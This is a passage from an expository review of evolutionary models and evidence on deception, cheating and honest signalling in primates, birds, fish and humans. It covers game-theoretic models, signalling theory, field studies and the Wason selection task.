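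Better recognition of open defectors also helped cooperation less than one would expect. At a deception cost of 0.2, it reduced open defection but left more room for deceivers, and over part of the range the share of cooperators hardly changed. This suggests that a population may gain little from improving its defences against only one kind of cheat. But the result depends on the assumption that nobody can ever detect deceivers. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could sometimes expose them, the cost of deception would only be a disadvantage.

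### Do more cooperative primates deceive more?

McNally and Jackson also tested their idea on real species. Each new form of cooperation gives deceivers something else to exploit, so species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more, provided that deception does not destroy the cooperation. They gave 24 primate species a cooperation score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. For deception, they used Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and added later reports. They then fitted the equation

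log(deception + 1) = *a* + *β*₁ × (cooperation score) + *β*₂ × (neocortex size) + *β*₃ × log(research effort)

The analysis measured research effort by the number of scientific papers on the species since 1982. It also corrected for shared ancestry. The table gives the estimates for two measures of the neocortex, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
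|---|---|---|
| **Using neocortex ratio** | | |
| Cooperation score | 0.96 (0.34) | 0.72 (0.23) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (0.63) | −0.04 (0.43) |
| **Using neocortex volume** | | |
| Cooperation score | 0.97 (0.36) | 0.69 (0.23) |
| Log of neocortex volume | 0.34 (0.72) | 0.32 (0.47) |

The cooperation score significantly predicted deception in all four analyses, with *p*-values between 0.005 and 0.013. If the logarithms are natural, the deception figure plus one was about 2.6 times as high for each additional cooperative behaviour among free-ranging animals. Neocortex size, which had predicted deception in Byrne and Corp's study, was not significant in any of the four. The results were similar when McNally and Jackson left out the later reports.

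They call this initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test, partly because almost all the records of deception are anecdotes. The cooperation score records only whether each behaviour is present, so a species that shares food once a year gets the same point as one that shares every day. Negative results are also hard to publish, and the control for research effort may not fully remove this bias.

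The model also concerns only deceivers that hide their failure to cooperate, whereas the catalogue covers deception of every kind. The baboon that stared across the valley, for example, was escaping an attack. McNally and Jackson also note that deception is strongly associated with measures of general intelligence in primates, so a difference in intelligence that neocortex size does not capture could explain why cooperation and deception go together. The correlation is evidence for a link, but it cannot show that cooperation caused the deception, still less that the two are in the kind of balance the model describes. A closer test would be whether deception is more frequent where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice, as McNally and Jackson also predict.

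### When preferences evolve as well

In McNally and Jackson's model, an individual inherits a fixed way of behaving. In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), an individual instead inherits preferences about the outcomes of a game, and these need not match the individual's fitness. For example, it might prefer to cooperate with a cooperator even though it would have more offspring by cheating. Individuals act on their preferences, and selection favors the preferences that lead to higher fitness.

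Preferences of this kind can be useful if others can see them, because a partner that recognises someone who truly prefers mutual cooperation can safely cooperate. But mimics can then exploit that partner by appearing to have the preference and cheating. Earlier models usually fixed in advance how well individuals could read one another. Heller and Mohlin wanted the ability to read and to mislead others to evolve too.

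They therefore give each individual a cognitive level, a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 has no effect on fitness, and each higher level reduces fitness by more than the one below it. When two individuals at different levels meet, the higher-level one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it knows its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what it will do. The opponent then does whatever seems best given that belief. This form of deception is very powerful, and victims never become more sceptical with experience.

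If the deception fails, or if both individuals are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences correctly. They then play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither could better satisfy its preferences by changing only its own choice.

### The secret handshake

Heller and Mohlin's main result builds on an argument that Robson introduced in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). The argument starts with a population stuck in an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome. A few mutants appear with a signal, known as a secret handshake, that does not reduce their fitness and that only they respond to. They behave like everyone else when they meet ordinary members of the population, but switch to the better outcome when they recognise one another. They therefore do as well as the others in most meetings and better in a few, so they spread.

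The argument also applies to a population of monkeys that never groom one another. Mutants that groom only those who give the handshake would get 0 from everyone else, like the rest of the population, but 2 from one another. But another mutant could give the handshake, accept the grooming and refuse to return it. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya showed that this second kind of mutant can invade. Cooperation may then return with a new signal. In the published version (2001), they found that cooperation occurs for a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare.

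In Heller and Mohlin's model, visible preferences serve as the handshake. An impostor can still fake them, but only by developing a higher cognitive level than the individual it deceives, which lowers its fitness.

### Only efficient outcomes can be stable

Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the largest possible combined fitness, not counting the fitness they lose to cognition. They prove that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair of individuals plays the efficient outcome. The exceptions are games where different outcomes give exactly equal payoffs or equal totals. They use "stable" in a slightly weak sense, in which a few newcomers can never do better than the residents but may do equally well and persist.

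The proof has two main steps. First, each type must play efficiently with itself. Otherwise, a mutant with almost the same preferences could treat everyone else as that type does but play efficiently with other mutants, and it would spread by the secret-handshake argument. Second, a mixture of two types is unstable if each plays efficiently with its own kind but they play inefficiently with each other. If one type becomes slightly more common, its members meet their own kind more often and do better, so it becomes more common still.

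Once everyone plays the same efficient action, a higher cognitive level brings no benefit but still reduces fitness, so selection removes the individuals that maintain one. In the stable population, everyone is at level 1 and no one deceives. For Heller and Mohlin, an arms race in cleverness therefore happens away from a stable state or in the exceptional games.

A population of honest cooperators still has to withstand deceivers, and for this Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception. Let *k*(*n*) be the fitness lost by having level *n*, and *P*(*n*) the chance that a level-*n* individual deceives one at level 1. Then

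effective cost of deception = the smallest value of *k*(*n*) / *P*(*n*) over all levels *n* ≥ 2

The efficient outcome is stable if the gain from deviating is no greater than a threshold, which is roughly the fitness lost per successful deception by the deceivers who lose the least. The gain from deviating is the fitness an individual could add by acting differently while its partner does not. This result applies to games in which players have some way to punish, such as refusing to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that can be stable, and if deceivers lose too little fitness, there is no stable state.

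With the payoffs used earlier, an individual that defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 1.0, a gain of 0.5. Suppose level 2 costs 0.10 and deceives level-1 individuals 25% of the time, while level 3 costs 0.36 and succeeds 60% of the time. The ratios of cost to success rate are 0.40 and 0.60, and the effective cost is the lower of the two, 0.40. Cooperation is not stable, because a level-2 deceiver gains 0.125 on average (25% of 0.5) at a cost of 0.10. If level-1 individuals were harder to fool and level 2 succeeded only 15% of the time, its ratio would rise to 0.67. The effective cost would then be 0.60, and cooperation would be stable. Lowering the success rate of deception can therefore stabilize cooperation just as raising its cost can.

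Heller and Mohlin do not analyse what happens when no stable state exists. They suggest that the population might cycle for ever between a state where almost everyone is naive and cooperative and one where several cognitive levels coexist and cooperation is poor. If so, deceivers would keep returning, but the model gives no figure for how common they would be on average.

### If equals cannot read each other

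The conclusion that stable populations must be efficient depends heavily on individuals at the same level seeing each other's preferences. In a 2015 draft of *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin examined the opposite assumption. (The draft's main model also differs from the published one because a higher-level individual always deceives a lower one.) When equals cannot see each other's preferences, any outcome in which a lone deviator would do worse can be stable, even if it is inefficient, including universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The secret handshake no longer works because mutants that would like to cooperate with their own kind cannot recognize each other.

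In their published paper, Heller and Mohlin consider an intermediate case, where an individual that escapes deception reads its opponent correctly only some of the time. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is still unstable. Mutual cooperation is also unstable, however demanding deception is, because a cheat can sometimes go unrecognised without a higher cognitive level. They show that such games have no stable state of the kind they study whenever reading is possible but imperfect.

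This limits what the model can tell us about real animals, which surely read one another imperfectly. Its most optimistic result, a stable population of cooperators with no deceivers, requires individuals to read each other perfectly whenever deception fails. The model also assumes that following complicated preferences does not reduce fitness. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that if complicated strategies do reduce fitness, selection within a single game favours a simple fixed action. Unconditional cooperators might then replace the conditional cooperators that keep cheats out, as happened in McNally, Brown and Jackson's simulations.

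### Games where deceivers persist

Heller and Mohlin's result does not apply to zero-sum games. Every outcome of such a game has the same total payoff and is therefore efficient, so mutants have nothing to gain from a secret handshake. In rock-paper-scissors, an individual at a higher cognitive level can trick one at a lower level into playing rock, then play paper. The deceiver gets 1 and the victim −1, while individuals at the same level choose at random and average 0. Several cognitive levels can coexist permanently because the more successful deceivers also give up more fitness to support their cognition.

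This can be very wasteful. Suppose that being at level 2 lowers an individual's payoff by 1 and that level 2 always deceives level 1, while higher levels lower the payoff too much to be worthwhile. If 90% of the population is at level 2, a level-1 individual loses nine meetings out of ten and averages −0.9. A level-2 individual wins one meeting in ten but loses 1 to its cognition, so it also averages −0.9. Everyone would get 0 if nobody were at level 2, yet no individual can do better by changing level. However, a tiny change to the payoffs can take the game out of the exceptional class, and the only possible stable state is then again one where everybody is at level 1 and plays efficiently.

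Deceivers can also persist in a less artificial case, where preferences depend on the opponent. In the hawk-dove game, two peaceful players get 1 each and two aggressive ones get 0. When an aggressive player meets a peaceful one, the aggressive player gets 1 + *g* and the peaceful one gets 1 − *l*. Heller and Mohlin describe a population whose members are peaceful towards their own kind but deceive and exploit those at lower cognitive levels. This population is stable if *g* is greater than *l* and each additional cognitive level reduces fitness by a small enough amount.

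For example, if *g* = 0.8, *l* = 0.2 and level 2 reduces fitness by 0.5, the population settles at half level 1 and half level 2, as long as level 3 reduces fitness too much to spread. Both types then have a fitness of 0.9. If level-1 individuals become more common, deceivers find more victims and do better, which restores the balance. But *g* > *l* means that exploitation gives the deceiver more than it takes from the victim. In McNally and Jackson's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains *c* and its partner loses *b*, so exploitation always reduces the pair's total payoff.

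### Why the models disagree about deceivers

In both models, whether cooperators can keep deceivers out depends on the cost of deception relative to its benefit. The thresholds differ because the models make different assumptions about failed deception. McNally and Jackson's deceivers never cooperate, so they lose the benefits of cooperation when they are detected. Heller and Mohlin's deceivers know whether the deception has worked and can cooperate when it has not, so they lose nothing beyond the cost of their cognition when it fails. With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and a fixed 84% chance of success, a cost of 0.26 is enough to keep out McNally and Jackson's deceivers, but Heller and Mohlin's would invade at any cost below 0.42.

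The models differ more on what happens after deceivers enter the population. In McNally and Jackson's worked example, deceivers can make up almost three-quarters of the population when *d* is just above 0.05, while the rest continue to cooperate. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a stable population playing the prisoner's dilemma has no deceivers. Much of this difference comes from the rule for detection. Heller and Mohlin keep the chance of deceiving a given opponent fixed, however many deceivers there are. When McNally and Jackson do the same, they also find no stable mixture.

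McNally and Jackson's mixtures are inefficient, so mutants that could reliably recognise one another and cooperate only among themselves should be able to invade them. The same mutants could also restore cooperation in a population of open defectors, a state that is permanent in McNally and Jackson's model. The model's conditional cooperators cannot reliably recognise one another because they judge a partner only by its apparent behaviour, which a deceiver can fake.

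For primates, McNally and Jackson's assumptions seem closer to the truth in one important respect, because monkeys and apes cannot see one another's preferences directly and have to judge by behaviour. They also plausibly learn from being cheated, like the baboon that kept a hand on his antelope. But Heller and Mohlin suggest, more generally, that individuals play many different games in a lifetime and that an ability developed for one can be useful in others. A clever animal might therefore keep its capacity for deception because it helps in contests over food or mates, even if deceiving its regular partners no longer benefits it. They do not model this, so how often such an animal would deceive those partners remains an open question.

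## Why most signals stay honest

The deceivers in the last two models hide a failure to cooperate. Animals also deceive through signals such as alarm calls, threats and courtship displays. Until the 1970s, as Hurd (2010) recounts in *Honest Signaling*, most researchers in animal behaviour assumed that signals gave accurate information and that both sender and receiver benefited. This assumption is hard to reconcile with conflict, because a weak animal that reveals its weakness in a fight encourages its opponent to continue.

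In *Animal signals: information or manipulation?* (1978), Dawkins and Krebs argued that animals signal to influence others, whether or not the signal informs them. Krebs and Dawkins added the receivers' side in 1984, and Noble (1999) sets out their argument in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. Suppose dogs tend to bare their teeth before they bite. A dog that notices this can retreat in time. Krebs and Dawkins called this mind-reading, although the dog only has to predict what its opponent will do. But once dogs retreat from bared teeth, a dog that doesn't intend to fight can frighten others by baring its own.

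Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race to follow, in which receivers become harder to persuade and signallers become louder and more extravagant. But where both sides benefit from the message, receivers are eager to respond, so selection should favour signals that are as quiet and easy to produce as possible. Krebs and Dawkins called these signals "conspiratorial whispers".

### How many lies listeners will tolerate

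If every fighter claimed to be strong, opponents would do better to ignore the claim, and making it would achieve nothing. Deceptive signals therefore work only when enough other signals are honest.

How much honesty receivers need depends on what they risk. Suppose a bird loses food worth 1 unit of fitness whenever it flees, and an average of 20 units whenever it ignores a real predator. If a share *p* of alarm calls is genuine, fleeing is better as long as 20*p* is greater than 1. The bird should keep fleeing even if 94% of the calls are false. A female choosing a mate has less reason to tolerate so many false signals, because she loses little by ignoring one good male among many.

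Hurd reports that in some birds about half of all alarm calls come when no predator is present, and that the caller takes food the others have uncovered. He suggests that the listeners may be gambling at known odds, and that calling them deceived would then be misleading. But each false alarm still fits Hurd's own definition of deception, because the caller profits from the others doing what would be right if a predator were there.

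An honest signal is one that is reliable enough on average for receivers to gain by responding to it, even if many individual uses are false. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) write in *A general signalling theory* that signals can persist without being honest even on average. This is true if "honest on average" means that most uses are true, as the alarm calls show. But it is harder to see how a response could last if receivers lost by it overall. Even fish that are drawn to an anglerfish's lure may gain overall from approaching things that look like food, because, as Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues explain in *Honest signalling made simple*, anglerfish are rare compared with the real food that the lure resembles.

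### When both sides want the same thing

An animal has no reason to lie if the truth leads the receiver to do what the animal wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the sender's and receiver's interests overlap only partly. They studied cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding.

In a simple model, a chick's hunger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The parent wants to give that many units of food, but the chick wants 10 more. The chick cannot reliably report its exact hunger, because it would add 10 and the parent would learn to subtract 10. But two vague calls can work, one for hunger below 30 and one for hunger above it. The parent responds to each call with the average for its range, 15 units for the low call and 65 for the high one. A chick with a hunger of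 20 wants 30 units, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully gives the low call. A chick with a hunger of exactly 30 wants 40 units, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the calls.

Three different calls can be reliable if the chick wants only 5 units more than the parent would give, but no free call can be informative if it wants 25 or more. Free signals therefore become vaguer as interests diverge, and they stop carrying any information well before the two sides want opposite things.

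Noble used simulations to test the prediction about whispers. In each meeting, one animal knew something the other did not, such as whether there was food nearby, and could signal to it. Signalling and responding each reduced fitness by 1 unit. Across 121 combinations of benefits and losses, reliable signalling lasted almost only where both animals gained more fitness than they lost by signalling or responding. When the strength of the signal could also evolve, signalling reduced fitness most where the receiver barely benefited, and reduced it less as the receiver's benefit grew. This supports a limited version of Krebs and Dawkins's prediction, in which both persuasion and whispers occur among animals that benefit from communicating.

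However, Noble's game leaves out the lies that would benefit a signaller most. A signaller in the game gains nothing by attracting a receiver when there is no food, and wherever interests conflict, one of the two loses by taking part even when the signal is true. In courtship and threats, by contrast, the receiver benefits from responding to some signallers but not others.

Even animals in conflict share some interests. Each wants the other to give way, but, as Hurd points out, both would prefer to avoid a fight that injures them. This gives them a reason to exchange some information about their strength before they fight.

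### Costs that fall harder on liars

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are wasteful. On this view, a peacock that survives despite his enormous train has proved that he is fit enough to bear it. Many biologists were sceptical until *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate Zahavi.

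In one of Grafen's examples, a male's chance of survival is *q*^*a*, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is how strongly he advertises. His fitness is this chance multiplied by his reproductive success. Suppose two males, one with a quality of 0.9 and the other 0.5, each raise *a* from 1 to 2. The first male's chance of survival falls from 90% to 81%, and the second's falls from 50% to 25%. If the stronger signal increases each male's reproductive success by 30%, the first male's fitness rises by 17%, while the second's falls by 35%. Only the better male gains by advertising more, so females can rely on the signal.

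Signals can also be reliable because liars have less to gain. Begging may attract predators to a hungry chick and a well-fed one equally, but the hungry chick benefits more from a meal. A well-fed chick that begs just as hard may therefore lose more than it gains.

### Why honest signallers need not pay

The harm that a lie would do to a liar's own fitness deters it from lying. The signal's effect on honest animals is irrelevant to this, so an honest signal need not harm the animal that sends it, although many biologists concluded from Grafen's model that it must. In the following invented example, any male that gives a signal gains 3 units of fitness from the females' response. The table shows the signal's other effects on his fitness.

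| Effect on a strong male | Effect on a weak male | Who gains by signalling |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | Strong males only |
| 0 | −4 | Strong males only |
| +1 | −4 | Strong males only |
| −2 | −2 | Both |

The signal is reliable in the first three rows, although it burdens strong males only in the first. In the last row, it burdens every male and gives females no information.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for signals that vary continuously. Let *ẑ* be the amount that the receiver would do best to give a particular signaller, and *z* the amount the signaller asks for. When costs and benefits simply add up, honesty is stable if the signaller's fitness close to *ẑ* has the form

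fitness = *B* + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)²

Here *B* is the benefit of receiving *ẑ*, *D* is the effect of the honest signal itself on the sender's fitness, and *ε* is any positive number. Fitness is highest when *z* equals *ẑ*, whatever the value of *D*. If *ε* is 0.5, a chick that asks for 2 units too many loses 2 units of fitness, whether honest begging is harmful, harmless or beneficial to it. When fitness is survival multiplied by reproduction, as in Grafen's model, the algebra is more complicated, but honest signals can still be harmless or beneficial.

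Számadó and colleagues want biologists to explain honesty by trade-offs instead of costs. An animal faces a trade-off when it cannot increase one thing, such as mating success, without reducing another, such as survival. In their account, signals are reliable when animals in different condition face different trade-offs. They cite an experiment with people, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022). Participants were honest whenever the trade-off depended on their condition, whether the signal was costly, free or immediately beneficial.

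A signal can also be dishonest even when it is risky to produce. Some birds, for example, pretend to have a broken wing, which attracts predators. Számadó and colleagues predict that dishonest signals will appear where all signallers face the same trade-off. If an edible butterfly can produce a poisonous species' wing pattern as easily as the poisonous species can, nothing stops it from doing so. They also expect animals near death to exaggerate their sexual signals, because they have little life left to lose. Many studies support this, but some do not.

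The peacock's train was Zahavi's best-known example. The 2023 paper by Számadó and colleagues cites findings that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. The second finding is weak evidence that the train imposes no burden, because stronger males could have longer trains and still take off faster. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars, although money spent on one cannot be spent on the other.

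Chisausky and colleagues agree that what matters is how much a cheater could lose, and that the handicap principle does not hold for all honest signals. But they object to discarding handicaps altogether, since a species like the one in the first row of the table could exist. Fieldwork would have to show how many such species there are. Their objection seems right. The trade-off account is more general, but it can be fitted to almost any honest signal, so it becomes informative only when someone measures what a liar would lose.

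### Punishment and signals that are hard to fake

Other animals can keep signals honest by punishing liars. Some paper wasps have broken black patches on their faces that indicate fighting ability, and the markings probably take almost nothing to produce. Chisausky and colleagues describe research showing that weak wasps with the markings of strong fighters receive more aggression from other wasps. If no wasp bluffs, none receives this extra aggression, so the signal can be reliable and place almost no burden on the wasps that use it.

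The threat works only if other animals test the signal often enough and a bluffer cannot escape unharmed when tested. Testing is risky, since the wasp may be as strong as it looks. Ignoring the bluffer's later signals is a safer punishment, but it requires the receiver to recognise individuals and meet them again.

A few signals, which biologists call indices, are reliable because an animal cannot fake them. When a spider shakes a web, its weight determines how much the web moves, so a rival can judge its weight from the shaking. The deep roar of a red deer stag is a less certain case. Larger stags have longer necks, which make their roars deeper, but a stag could in principle grow a long neck without becoming a better fighter. Chisausky and colleagues suspect that most supposed indices are like this, and that animals could fake them but would harm themselves too much in other ways. An unfakable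 signal has to display the quality that interests the receiver, so an acrobatic dance can prove agility but not skill at finding food.

### Stable minorities of bluffers

Each of these mechanisms can fail for some animals some of the time. Rufus Johnstone and Grafen showed in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) that a stable signalling system needs to be honest only on average. In their model, different kinds of signaller give the same signal, and receivers respond to its average meaning because they cannot tell the kinds apart. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and shops accept every $20 bill as worth $19. People keep using the bills even though counterfeiters continue to profit.

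In 2000 Számadó found that bluffers and honest animals can also coexist in a model of threats by Magnus Enquist. Animals in Enquist's model are strong or weak, know their own strength, and choose between a "strong" and a "weak" signal, both of them free. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

- The animals compete in pairs for food worth 6 units, and 40% of them are strong.
- Honest weak animals give the weak signal. They flee unharmed from the strong signal and fight each other, which brings each an average of 2.
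- Bluffers are weak animals that give the strong signal. An honest weak animal flees from a bluffer, which gets all 6 units.
- Strong animals attack anyone else that gives the strong signal. A bluffer flees too late and loses 5. Two bluffers flee from each other and get nothing.

If *h* is the share of honest weak animals in the whole population, they average 2*h*, and bluffers average 6*h* − 0.4 × 5, or 6*h* − 2. These are equal when *h* is 0.5, so the population settles at 40% strong animals, 50% honest weak ones and 10% bluffers. If bluffers rise to 20%, they average 0.4 while honest weak animals average 0.8, so the number of bluffers falls. At 5%, bluffers average 1.3 and honest weak animals 1.1, so the number of bluffers rises. Bluffers do worse as they become more common because fewer honest weak animals remain to frighten. This is negative frequency dependence, as in McNally and Jackson's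 mixture of deceivers and cooperators, but here the receivers never get better at detecting lies.

One in five strong signals is now a bluff. An honest weak animal should still flee, because standing its ground would gain 6 units in a fifth of cases and lose 5 in the rest, an average loss of 2.8. Standing its ground would be better only if more than about 45% of strong signals were bluffs.

The example shows that a mixture can last once it exists, but not that one will evolve. Later simulations of Enquist's game gave conflicting results on whether one will. Populations that began with random strategies very often ended with no informative signals, whereas those that began with a few honest and bluffing strategies were more likely to keep them.

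Full honesty can also be hard to reach. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game*, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found in 1997 that stable honesty can require signals so burdensome that both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. In 2013 Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed partial honesty as a solution. In this equilibrium, some animals signal even though they don't deserve a response, and receivers respond only part of the time. It can be stable whether the burden of signaling is small or large, and simulated populations can reach it.

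### False alarms in the wild

Fork-tailed drongos, black songbirds of southern Africa, steal food with false alarms. They follow meerkats and birds such as pied babblers, and give alarm calls when a predator approaches. They also call when there is no predator but one of the animals has found food. The animal flees and the drongo takes the food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* notes that babblers defend themselves better by heeding the drongos' alarms, so they have to tolerate some theft.

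In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (2014), Tom Flower, Matthew Gribble and Amanda Ridley studied how drongos keep stealing food with false alarm calls. Stolen food made up nearly a quarter of what the drongos ate. They used about 50 types of alarm call, most of them imitations of other species. When a victim stopped responding, a drongo often switched to a different call, and its next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the researchers played recorded alarms to babblers, the babblers responded less to a repeated call, but changing the call prevented this decline.

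This is good evidence that frequent deception weakens a signal and that a deceiver can partly avoid the problem by having many signals. As with many of the primates' tricks, simple learning could explain the drongos' behaviour.

Other victims pay attention to who is calling. Siberian jays live in territorial groups, and intruding neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to wild breeding jays. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. This defence is more selective than getting used to a call, and it lets the jays keep responding to the warnings they most need. Tufted capuchin monkeys, by contrast, often ignore alarm calls given during contests over food, according to Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012)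 in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*.

### Cleaner fish and their customers

Cleaner wrasse live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. A single cleaner can inspect more than 2,000 clients a day. Cleaners prefer the client's protective mucus, but eating it harms the client. This is cheating but not necessarily deception. In *Cooperation and deception*, Brosnan and Bshary distinguish cheating, which benefits one animal immediately at its partner's expense, from deception, which also involves manipulating the partner.

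A client with access to several cleaners can swim away from one that bites and visit another next time, while a client with only one cleaner in its territory can chase it. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter imitated both responses in an aquarium in 2005. They offered cleaners two foods on a plate, and when a cleaner ate the food it preferred, they either removed the plate or chased the cleaner with it. In both cases the cleaners learned to eat more of the food they liked less, much as a cooperative cleaner eats parasites and leaves the client's mucus alone.

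Being watched has a similar effect. In another experiment, published in 2006, Bshary and Grutter found that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating. They also found that cleaners ate more of the less preferred food when this gave them access to a second plate, which represented a watching client. Ana Pinto and colleagues later found that cleaners also cheated real clients less in front of an audience. Brosnan and Bshary cite research arguing that bystanders may be a strong influence on cooperation that biologists have neglected. They add that animals will gather information about partners only if it is worth the effort, which may require partners to differ a good deal.

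An audience gives cleaner fish a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to fake cooperation. In field observations published in 2002, Bshary saw cleaners stroke small clients with their fins, apparently for no immediate benefit, and then bite the larger clients this attracted.

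## How humans detect cheats and liars, and how well

In a 1971 paper that shaped most later research on human cheating, the biologist Robert Trivers used cleaner fish, birds' warning calls and human friendship to explain how natural selection could favour helping unrelated individuals who later return the help. Trivers thought that people cheat more subtly than a fish that bites. A gross cheat gives nothing back, while a subtle cheat gives something back but less than the partner would have given in the same position.

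Suppose two neighbours exchange favours that each take 1 unit from the giver and are worth 3 to the receiver. If both do ten favours, each ends up with 20. If one returns only seven favours for the other's ten, the cheat gets 23 and the victim 11. The victim is still much better off than with no neighbour, so ending the exchange would be a mistake. To notice the shortfall, the victim would also have to keep count, over months, of favours that are hard to compare.

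Trivers argued that subtle cheating favoured emotions that protect people from it. Indignation stops the victim from giving indefinitely and frightens the cheat into doing better, and guilt leads a cheat who has been caught to make amends and save the relationship. But a cheat can also pretend to be sorry, or act outraged to extract a favour that nobody owes. Such faking should favour suspicion of people whose generosity or remorse seems calculated, which should then favour better faking, in the same kind of spiral as Humphrey's ratchet.

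If the argument is right, people should be good at noticing when someone has broken a bargain and when someone is lying. Psychologists have mostly studied these two abilities separately, with very different results.

### The four-card problem

Most of the evidence on cheater detection comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966, now called the Wason selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If there is an A on one side, then there is a 2 on the other." Participants say which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. In another version with the same structure, each card shows what a customer in a bar is drinking on one side and the customer's age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18.

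| Letter version | Drinking version | Could the other side reveal a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes, if it shows a 5, or an age of 16 |
| B | Coke | No, the rule does not cover this card |
| 2 | Aged 24 | No, anything on the other side is allowed |
| 5 | Aged 16 | Yes, if it shows an A, or beer |

The answer is the first and last cards. Most people find this obvious in the bar version and difficult in the letter version. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only 5 of the first 128 students Wason tested got a letter problem right. Almost half chose the equivalents of A and 2, and a third chose only the A.

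One explanation was familiarity, since students know about drinking laws and may remember someone breaking them. In *The logic of social exchange* (1989), the psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed instead that natural selection had given people a special ability to reason about exchange. In a social contract, as she used the term, a person may take a benefit only after meeting some requirement. A cheat takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, and Cosmides predicted that people would look for cheats however unfamiliar the contract was.

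To test this, Cosmides invented rules that no Harvard student could have seen before. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. In one story, cassava root was a prized food reserved for tattooed men, which made the rule a social contract. In another, the rule only described a pattern, perhaps because tattooed men happened to live where cassava grew.

Cosmides also switched the two halves of some contracts to test whether people were looking for cheats or reasoning logically. The cassava rule became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who does not eat cassava breaks this rule, but the cheat is still the man who eats it without a tattoo. Each experiment had 24 participants. The table shows the percentage who chose the cards that could expose a cheat or, where the rule was only descriptive, the logically correct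 cards.

| Experiment | Unfamiliar social contract | Unfamiliar descriptive rule | Familiar descriptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract as a law | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 2. Contract as a private exchange | 71% | 25% | 38% |
| 3. Switched law | 67% | 12% | 50% |
| 4. Switched private exchange | 75% | 25% | 58% |

Familiarity helped a little, but an unfamiliar contract helped more. With the switched contracts, only one of 48 students chose the logically correct cards, so the contracts had not made the students better at logic.

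Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that usually 65–80% of people solve social contract problems, compared with 5–30% for problems with descriptive rules. Children of three or four can detect cheats in simple versions of the social contract problems, and so can the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

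### What the cards measure

Few researchers now doubt that people do much better on social contracts, but the reason is disputed. Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto think that the puzzle tests how people understand sentences, and that participants hardly reason at all. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995), which they wrote with Francesco Cara, argues that people pick the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. "If there is an A, then there is a 2" brings to mind a card with an A and a 2, so people choose those. A law about beer exists to forbid something, so it brings to mind an underage drinker.

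If this is right, a descriptive rule should be just as easy to check when its violation is easy to picture and worth knowing about. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes a test using stories in which nobody cheats. In one, a prince boasts that his country has no serious economic problems and claims that anyone of working age there has a job. A violation is an unemployed person, and 70% of participants chose the right cards. When the prince instead claimed that anyone over 65 has no job, only 25% did.

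Sperber and Girotto also object to the switched contracts. Suppose someone tells a stranger, "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10." Only the person making the offer can break this promise. Participants asked which strangers broke the rule can make sense of the question only by assuming that the rule also works in reverse, so that anyone who gets $10 must hand over a watch. On that reading, the cards that expose a cheat are also the logically correct ones. This is a strong objection because the switched contracts were the best evidence that people were doing something other than logic.

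Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that a specialised mental system should override a more general one whenever both apply. They also reported an experiment that didn't use the word "if". Villagers said that they wanted potatoes, a farmer said that he wanted corn, and participants still chose the cards that could reveal a cheat. But the instructions asked participants to find anyone who had cheated. Sperber and Girotto argued that this made the problem trivial, since participants could simply match the cards to a definition. When they asked people to find gliders, defined as aircraft without engines, in the same way, 73% chose correctly, compared with 68% for cheats.

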